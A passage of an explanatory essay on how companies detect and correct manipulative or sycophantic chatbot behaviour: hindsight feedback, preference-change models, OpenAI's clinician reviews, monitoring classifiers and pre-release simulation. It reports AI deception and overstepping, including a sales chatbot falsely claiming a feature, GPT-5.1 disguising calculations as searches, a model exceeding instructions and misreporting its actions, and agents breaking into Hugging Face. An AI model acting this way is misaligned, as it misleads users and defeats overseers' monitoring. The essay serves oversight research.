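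Orchinik and Rand measured whether people resisted persuasion, not whether they recognised it. Participants may have become better at spotting one-sided arguments, or they may have discounted everything the chatbot said. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations or show how often the warning caused a false alarm, because every chatbot was trying to persuade and there was no honest one for comparison. People's general trust in AI did not fall detectably, which is mildly reassuring, but they might still have rejected sound advice in the conversation that followed.

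False alarms matter because most replies are presumably not manipulative. Suppose 1 reply in 100 is manipulative, and a warned user catches 80 per cent of those but also suspects 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 replies, the user would correctly suspect 8 and wrongly suspect about 50. If the user reported all of them, about six out of seven complaints would be mistaken, and the staff who read them might stop taking them seriously.

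Explaining a tactic after the fact also seems to help some people recognise it. One participant in the interviews said of the flattery, "I wouldn't have realized [it was manipulation] if it wasn't pointed out". If the paper's two counts for flattery do reflect the interviewer's explanation, eight more people recognised the tactic after hearing it, though some may just have been agreeing with the interviewer. Shi and colleagues don't report how often people suspected the neutral replies, so their study gives no false-alarm rate either.

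A second model could provide such explanations automatically by flagging tactics during a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues built part of such a system when they used a language model to label eight manipulative tactics and checked its labels against more than 5,000 human judgements. But they did not show the labels to participants, so the experiments did not test whether flags would help users.

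The results also suggest that a flagging tool could draw people's attention to the wrong tactics. Appeals to fear and guilt were two of the three tactics the model used most, but they were associated with smaller changes in belief. A tool that flagged every instance would often warn people about pressure they were already resisting. It would be more useful if its designers first measured which tactics change people's minds without arousing suspicion, and focused on those.

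## Asking users again once they know the outcome

Warnings and flags are meant to help people notice manipulation while they are still talking to the chatbot. A company could instead ask for hindsight feedback, which is a rating that someone gives after learning how the chatbot's advice turned out. The woman who took her ticket to the station didn't need to recognise any tactic to learn that the chatbot had misled her.

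In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a shopping chatbot. They point out that people who rate a conversation before they know the outcome are partly predicting that outcome, and the chatbot has just influenced their prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making customers optimistic, whether or not they have reason to be.

### One television, rated twice

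In the experiment, a shop offers three versions of a product. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features, but the customer has to ask about the features. Each customer has one firm requirement and may also want to pay as little as possible.

One simulated customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing did not state the resolution. A model trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought B. A model trained with hindsight recommended C.

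Liang and colleagues score the real benefit of each choice. Buying nothing scores 0, and a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 0.77. If B turns out not to have 8K, it scores −1.

Suppose that before delivery, the customer gives 5 out of 5 to the conversation that seemed to save her $428 and 4 to the other. When the television arrives without 8K, she lowers the 5 to a 1. The method trains the model on comparisons between two conversations, so her original ratings would push it toward the false answer, while her revised ratings would push it toward the true one.

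Waiting for real deliveries would be slow, and exposing people to bad advice in order to collect their regrets would often be unethical. The researchers therefore simulated the outcomes:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model, called the world model, predicts what happens next, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
3. The evaluator learns this outcome and only then judges the conversation.

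The predictions need not be perfect, as long as the world model bases them on the facts about the product and not on the chatbot's sales pitch. If it got one outcome in five wrong, a false recommendation would look good 20 per cent of the time and a true one 80 per cent, so honest recommendations would still get better ratings on average. When the researchers replaced a 70-billion-parameter world model with the 7-billion-parameter model they were training, the average benefit to customers fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. However, a shop has a table of facts about its products, and there is no such table for predicting whether the man's café will pay its rent.

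### What hindsight changed

When trained on immediate feedback, one small Llama model received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. At least 71 per cent of them must have bought something unsuitable and would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight training, the average benefit rose to 0.18, still far below the maximum of 1.

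The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of another Llama model. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirement, and rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
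| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two models almost equally. An A/B test based on those ratings would have given a company no reason to choose the honest one.

This was an easy test of hindsight, however, because nobody spent their own money, the session took about five minutes, and the researchers told buyers whether the product was suitable. Real buyers may not notice a missing feature, or may persuade themselves that they never needed it. Participants who didn't buy received no new information, so their second ratings could not show whether the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of buying.

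Language models also supplied all the ratings used in training. In a separate check, the simulated judge picked the shop that most human participants preferred in every scenario, but there were only ten scenarios.

Liang and colleagues also describe a case where training with hindsight failed. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $770 and one at $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it and got what she asked for, so she would have no reason to lower her rating, although she had paid $180 too much. Asking users again helps only if the outcome reveals the lie, so it would catch the booking assistant that invented reservations, but probably not the one that talked people out of booking.

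### What people click and what they want to see

Recommender systems offer an earlier example of the gap between what people do and what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter, whose ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would reply to a post, linger on it, or engage with it in other ways.

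In February 2023, 806 American users judged the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers mixed the two sets in random order and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
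|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political only | +0.75 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement was of some use as a guide, since users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they valued its political tweets less. Judging by time spent alone, the company might have wrongly concluded that users preferred those too.

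Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by their answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The pool held only about 20 tweets per person, so a real platform might find better alternatives. Still, people who answer thoughtfully may ask for material that confirms their views, and a chatbot trained on such answers could become sycophantic in a way that looks more respectable.

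The survey was designed to collect more considered judgements than clicks, but people gave them before they could see any lasting consequences. The audit therefore supports asking people what they want, but provides little evidence about whether asking later helps.

### When the system changes the person who judges

Liang and colleagues assume that a customer's underlying preferences stay the same from the conversation to the final rating, which is reasonable for preferences about televisions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the system can change a user's preferences.

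They use θ (theta) for the person's state of mind, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgement. At each step t, the system takes an action a, and the situation changes from s to a new one. A reward R measures how good that step is according to someone in state θ. The system's objective is the total over n steps:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ), for t = 0 to n − 1

The formula is incomplete until someone decides whether θ is the person's state before the interaction (θ₀), at each step during it (θₜ), or after it (θₙ).

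In the researchers' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to seeing the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Source of θ | Never show the theories | Always show them | Best policy |
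|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Never |
| During | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always |
| After | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Always |

Influencing Bob is worthwhile only if there are at least three steps, if we judge by his state during the interaction. One step is enough if we judge by his state afterwards, because by then he approves even of the step that changed him.

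Asking users again lets a customer who misjudged a television correct their rating once it arrives. But the chatbot may have changed the person who gives the new rating. Some Claude users, for example, adopted false beliefs and stayed satisfied. Asking them again a month later would help only if something had changed their minds in the meantime.

### Why none of the three is always safe

Using Bob's original preferences protects him only if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, and to win him back if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their example is a therapy chatbot that encourages a client's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them at the start.

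Satisfying a person's original preferences can also lead him into a life he dislikes. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him to write, and he comes to hate it, but each further day he spends as a poet still counts as a success by his original preferences.

Having users judge moment by moment would spare Derek, although it failed Bob. Having them judge afterwards also sometimes helps. Someone who feels cheated after clicking on a sensational headline will rate it more accurately later, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored optimising over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

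It is difficult to find a formula that picks the right moment to ask in each case, as the researchers' example of Diana shows. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her fitness app to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more nudges, even at times when she is tired. The app's influence on Diana seems much more defensible than the system's influence on Bob, but her rewards are numerically identical to his. A formula that uses only those numbers must treat the two cases alike, so someone has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate.

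One cautious rule is that the system should act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to it doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it also stops the app from nudging Diana. A company could apply the idea less strictly by asking people what they want before and after a long series of conversations, and having staff review cases where the answers conflict. A conflict would not prove manipulation, since good teaching also changes what people want.

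### Trials that went back to users

Recent trials show that later questions can reveal what immediate ones miss. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o, most of them about health, careers or relationships. Of those who discussed such topics for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later, and found no lasting benefit compared with casual conversation. A company that asked only whether people followed the advice would have counted the advice as a success.

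*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a chatbot designed to seek a relationship improved people's mood more than one designed to avoid it. This benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and a month of use did not improve users' emotional or social health.

A delayed rating can also be more favourable to a chatbot than an immediate one. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one session with a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs reduced their distress a week later, compared with no session. An exploratory follow-up at one month suggested that a smaller benefit remained. Some participants found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, so they might have rated it lower immediately after the session.

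A chatbot can also change users' opinion of it before they are asked again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a chatbot for three weeks or were in a group without one. Users of a sycophantic chatbot came closer than users of a neutral one to wanting its advice as much as that of friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood explained much of this shift. A company that then asked these users to rate the chatbot would be surveying people whom the chatbot had already made more favourable to it.

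Sometimes it is unclear whether a chatbot has changed a user's mind for better or worse. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people thought about their careers either by talking to a GPT-4o agent or by writing in a journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their plans. The agent may have undermined good plans or helped people see that their plans were bad, and measuring commitment cannot show which happened.

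There is also evidence that immediate ratings do not always favour more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's first inclination. For a more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. Right after deciding, people rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

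This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer sycophancy, but they compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that told users they were in the wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic. People may like the current amount of flattery and not want more. The tasks in that study were also less personal than a quarrel with a partner, so hindsight feedback may matter more for the conversations people care about most.

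### The practical costs of waiting

The first drawback is delay. Liang and colleagues prove that a judgement gets closer to the true benefit when it covers a longer period of consequences, provided that later consequences count for less. If each month counted 90 per cent as much as the one before, a rating after one month would leave out 90 per cent of the total weight, and a rating after a year would still leave out 28 per cent. Meta replaced a disappointing version of its characters in about six weeks, so a survey after a year would mostly describe models that users no longer had. Delayed ratings could help train later models, but a company would still need a faster way to detect manipulation.

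Few users would answer a follow-up survey, and those who did might not be typical. People who had lost trust in the chatbot might be especially unlikely to reply. Suppose advice turns out badly for 200 of 1,000 users, and 2 per cent of those 200 reply, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The company would get 4 bad reports and 48 good ones. It would estimate that about 8 per cent of the advice had turned out badly, when the true figure was 20 per cent.

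Asking again also requires the company to keep a link between a person and a conversation for weeks or months. This conflicts with protections such as Anthropic's practice of removing the user's ID from rated conversations before using them. A message asking how a divorce or a medical test turned out could also distress the user, or reveal the matter to someone else who sees their phone. Users could choose in advance whether to receive a follow-up, but this would make the sample even less representative.

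Finally, outcomes have many causes. The café might fail because the chatbot encouraged a bad plan or because the street was closed for repairs. In the breakup trial, people without the chatbot also continued to recover, so a company that surveyed only its users would have given the chatbot too much credit.

With an A/B test and a delayed survey, a company wouldn't have to trace each outcome to a conversation. It would randomly give people one of two versions of the chatbot and compare how the two groups were doing a month later. To reliably detect a rise in bad outcomes from 20 to 22 per cent, it would need about 6,600 answers per group, or roughly 130,000 invitations per group if 5 per cent replied. A large company could manage this, but serious harm to a small minority could still go unnoticed in the average.

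Checking outcomes is much easier when they leave a record. Cursor already checks whether its model's edits remain in a user's project, and an online shop could check whether customers return what its chatbot recommended. The outcomes of personal advice rarely leave such a record, so a company would usually have to ask users.

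## How OpenAI monitors and corrects ChatGPT in use

A company can also correct a chatbot without relying on users' immediate or delayed opinions. In October 2025, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people who showed signs of psychosis, were thinking of suicide, or had become too attached to the chatbot. OpenAI used conversations with users to find where the model was going wrong, but clinicians helped decide what a better reply would be.

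### Clinicians in place of ratings

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a loop with five steps:

1. Staff define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. They measure it with tests, real conversations and research on users.
3. Outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions.
4. Staff retrain the model and change the product.
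5. They measure again, and repeat the process where needed.

The definitions are detailed guides to what good and bad replies look like. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's replies.

One of OpenAI's examples shows why user ratings would have been a poor substitute for clinicians' judgement. A user writes that aircraft are hovering over the house and stealing their thoughts, and begs for help. The retrained model acknowledges the fear but tells the user that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a friend or doctor. A user convinced of the plot might well give a thumbs-down to this reply, which a clinician can recognise as good.

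### How much the replies improved

OpenAI estimated how common these conversations were and measured the improvement in three ways.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in bad replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
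| Fall in bad replies, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good replies on an automated test, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The percentages are small, but 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in August 2025 would be about a million people. The groups overlap because one person can show several signs.

The headline claim of a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in bad replies comes from live traffic, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the share of replies that were bad before or after. A 65 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 40 per cent to 14 per cent. A reply was also classed as "bad" if it did not fully comply with the guides, so the bad replies could include some that were only clumsily phrased as well as some that confirmed a delusion.

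The reductions were smaller in clinicians' assessments than in automated tests. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of bad replies fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent. Clinicians who judged replies to difficult conversations on the same topic found a reduction of 39 per cent. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94 per cent on the automated test and 42 per cent in the clinicians' assessment.

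The two methods' different baselines probably do not explain the gap. The automated test compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had already said that GPT-5 gave over 25 per cent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians should, if anything, have seen a larger improvement.

A more likely reason is that the same guides shaped both the training and the automated test. A model can learn features that raise its automated score without improving as much in clinicians' judgement. However, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and inconsistent judgements tend to make a real improvement look smaller. The true figure may therefore lie between the two, but the clinicians' estimate is safer to rely on.

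### Which of these failures are manipulation

The three categories cover some manipulation, but also other failures. If ChatGPT told a lonely man that he needed nobody else, it would be manipulating him by exploiting a weakness in a way he would probably reject on reflection. This falls under emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. Agreeing that aircraft steal people's thoughts is sycophancy, and comes close to manipulation if the chatbot keeps reinforcing the belief. Failing to mention a crisis line to a suicidal person can be far more dangerous than flattery, but it is a failure of care rather than manipulation because it does not steer the person by exploiting a weakness.

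Even the answers OpenAI presents as good examples can be disputed. In one, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The retrained ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. A therapist might ask the same question, but it also invites another message, so the reply would score lower on a test that counted such closing lines as engagement bait.

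The three categories do not cover other kinds of manipulation, such as hidden sales pitches, covert political persuasion and false reports of finished work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements and lists harmful manipulation as a risk area. Listing the risk commits OpenAI to considering it, but to count manipulative replies, the company would still need definitions as detailed as those the clinicians reviewed.

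### Sycophancy in tests and in live traffic

OpenAI has measured ordinary flattery separately and published two results in August 2025 in the system card for GPT-5, the safety document that accompanied the model. An offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a sycophantic reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

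The live measurement matters because the April 2025 A/B test had counted only users' approval and return visits. By counting sycophantic replies instead, OpenAI could use the same kind of experiment to detect sycophancy. The result was preliminary, though, and OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If a grader used in training misses subtle flattery, the model may learn to flatter subtly, and a similar grader would then miss it in live traffic.

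After the October retraining, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists them with older tests for hate, extremism and other forbidden content. The company warns that the new tests may change and that future results may not be comparable with past ones. If OpenAI changes a test and the model together, outsiders cannot tell which change affected the score. OpenAI could avoid this by running both the old and new versions of the test for a few releases.

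By December 2026, sycophancy tests were part of a much larger programme. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

### Finding 1,000 conversations in a million

Random sampling works well for finding fairly common faults. If 1 reply in 50 were sycophantic, a sample of 10,000 replies would contain about 200 examples. But only about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a sample of the same size would contain about one. To study such conversations, a company has to search for them with a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories, and the classifier's mistakes become a serious problem.

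Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are bad, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they give the following result:

| | Bad conversations | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8 per cent, are correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but its report gives no figures for false alarms or missed cases.

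A company that counted every flagged conversation as bad would conclude that 1.1 per cent of conversations were bad, eleven times the true figure. It could also overlook an improvement, because if retraining halved the number of bad conversations to 500, the classifier would still raise 10,445 flags, only 4 per cent fewer than before.

Human review fixes much of this. If staff read a random 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, they would find about 83 bad ones. They could then estimate, without reading the rest, that about 900 of the flagged conversations were bad, give or take 190. A second, slower classifier could also check the flags first. If it kept 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, about 1,310 conversations would remain, of which 62 per cent would be bad, but it would miss another 90 bad conversations.

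Conversations that the classifier did not flag are harder to check. Only about 1 in 9,900 of them is bad, so staff who read a random 1,000 would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding even one. User reports can help because they do not depend on the classifier. Suppose staff confirm 200 complaints over several months and find that the classifier had flagged only 140 of those conversations. The classifier is then probably catching closer to 70 than 90 per cent of the faults that people complain about, and staff can read the other 60 conversations to see what it misses.

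This check works only for harm that users notice. To test the classifier on false beliefs that users still hold, a company could ask clinicians to write realistic examples, then count how many the classifier flags, but invented examples may be easier to detect than real ones.

Human review also intrudes on users' privacy, since the flagged conversations are likely to be among the most personal that people have. Anthropic avoided this in its analysis of Claude conversations by keeping staff away from the raw text, but that made errors harder to find.

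### Replaying old conversations through a new model

All of this monitoring begins after a model is released, but OpenAI now also tries to predict before release how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains the method. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts the bad replies and, after the release, checks its forecast against live traffic.

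OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions of how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur, which made it harder to reinterpret them afterwards. Across all the releases it studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. The worst were wrong by a factor of about ten. Where a behaviour had become much more or less common, the method predicted the change better than OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

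GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Users would have struggled to notice this form of deception, and those who got the right sum had no reason to complain. OpenAI found that an automated search through the simulated replies would have revealed the behavior before release.

Replaying real conversations also addresses two weaknesses of standard sycophancy tests. The replays include vulnerable users, who were missing from the tests that Williams and colleagues tried. They are also hard for a model to recognise as tests, so it is less likely to behave well only because it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.1 per cent of the replays and 5.4 per cent of the real conversations as tests, compared with close to 100 per cent of traditional tests.

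But the simulation covers only one reply at a time. That is enough to catch a companion that pleads when the user says goodbye, if the grader looks for it. It can miss slow manipulation, because the user's messages in a replay were responses to the old model. If the new model would have made a user dependent over fifty exchanges, a replay of the fifty-first would start from a conversation in which that had not happened. OpenAI's preliminary experiments with longer simulations did not meaningfully improve its forecasts, though this may be weak evidence about behaviours that take weeks to develop.

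The method also can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times a day. And OpenAI uses conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. Those who opt out may well be the people who discuss the most private matters, so the simulation could underestimate problems in such conversations.

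OpenAI gives lying about tools and disallowed sexual content as examples of the 20 behaviours it tracked. It does not say whether sycophancy was another, although the technique would be well suited to tracking it.

### Whether bad results now stop a release

After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception could block a launch even when users liked the model. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) says the tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done.

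The second fault resembles the booking assistant's false reports of success, which received good ratings. OpenAI found the second fault in tests and held the model back, which is good evidence that a behavioural fault can now stop a release.

The decision also had a commercial cost. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

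Flattery alone might not have the same effect. An agent that exceeds its instructions can damage a customer's files or break into someone else's computer, so customers have good reason to object. A sycophantic model may please its users, which would increase the pressure to release it. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny in September. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, and the company announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

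News organisations also differed on whether the decision was final. Beaumont describes a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases and described wider monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. Someone is therefore more likely to notice a fault after release, but only if the monitoring is designed to detect it. A system built to detect hacking and unauthorised actions could process every ChatGPT conversation without registering that the model had become more flattering.

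### Corrections left to users

OpenAI leaves some corrections to ChatGPT's users, who can choose a personality, adjust its warmth and enthusiasm, and press the thumbs-down button. ChatGPT also suggests a break during long sessions. OpenAI announced parental controls in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).

These controls accommodate different preferences. Someone who finds the default tone gushing can change it without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model. But a control helps only those who see a problem and want to fix it. A person who has come to depend on ChatGPT's approval is unlikely to choose a colder personality, and can dismiss a reminder to take a break with one click. Parental controls are an exception because a parent makes the decision.

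OpenAI's October report mentions the break reminders but gives no results for them. The 65 to 80 per cent reductions concern the model's replies, so they do not show whether the reminders changed anyone's behaviour. OpenAI could test this by giving reminders to a random half of its long-session users. Since people who close the app might return ten minutes later, it would also need to ask both groups after a month about their sleep, their friendships and whether they used ChatGPT more than they wanted to.

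Other corrections require nothing from the user. ChatGPT now uses what OpenAI calls safety summaries to recognise dangers that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary replies worse for users, but it also means that ratings of everyday chats would have given the company no reason to introduce them. So far the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. Emotional dependence would be a natural addition because it also builds up over many conversations.

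### What outsiders can check

The main objection to this system is that OpenAI defines the unwanted behaviour, builds the detectors, chooses which results to publish, and profits when people use ChatGPT more. Its managers were pushing for more daily users the same month it reported the improvements in emotional reliance. Even honest staff might draw the line between healthy use and dependence at a point where most heavy users fall on the healthy side.

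Part of OpenAI's answer is that it has outside advisers and tests its own forecasts. The clinicians influenced the definitions, and OpenAI published their results even though they were less flattering than those from the automated graders. Recording predictions before a release makes it harder to hide a bad forecast. But OpenAI recruited the clinicians, and only OpenAI can compare the forecasts with live traffic.

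OpenAI has also begun to disclose more faults. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how the company will investigate and report model behaviour it did not intend. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so the public still depends on OpenAI to recognise cases and decide which are worth reporting.

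Outside researchers can do some monitoring without OpenAI's data. The company repeated its simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the company used its own recent data. OpenAI found that the public data worked worst for technical tasks and for models acting as agents, where usage has changed most since volunteers contributed the chats two to three years earlier. This pattern is mildly encouraging for research on manipulation, because manipulation often happens in ordinary conversation. Outsiders could use WildChat to compare models' replies, but not to find out how many people are now becoming dependent on ChatGPT.

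Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to begin a six-week independent review of OpenAI's tests in early December 2026. According to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff would work inside OpenAI to examine how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and other faults. They would have access to selected evaluations, many transcripts from training and testing, and a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

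Transluce is not accepting payment, and it controls the content of its report. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

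The review could show whether OpenAI's tests would catch a manipulative model, which no outsider has been able to judge from the published scores. But the announced terms do not include access to users' live conversations, so Transluce may not be able to check the estimate that 0.15 per cent of users show signs of emotional reliance, or the claim that bad replies to them fell by 80 per cent. An auditor checking those figures would need to draw its own random sample of conversations, apply its own definitions, and have its own clinicians grade the replies, under privacy rules at least as strict as those for OpenAI's staff. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details.
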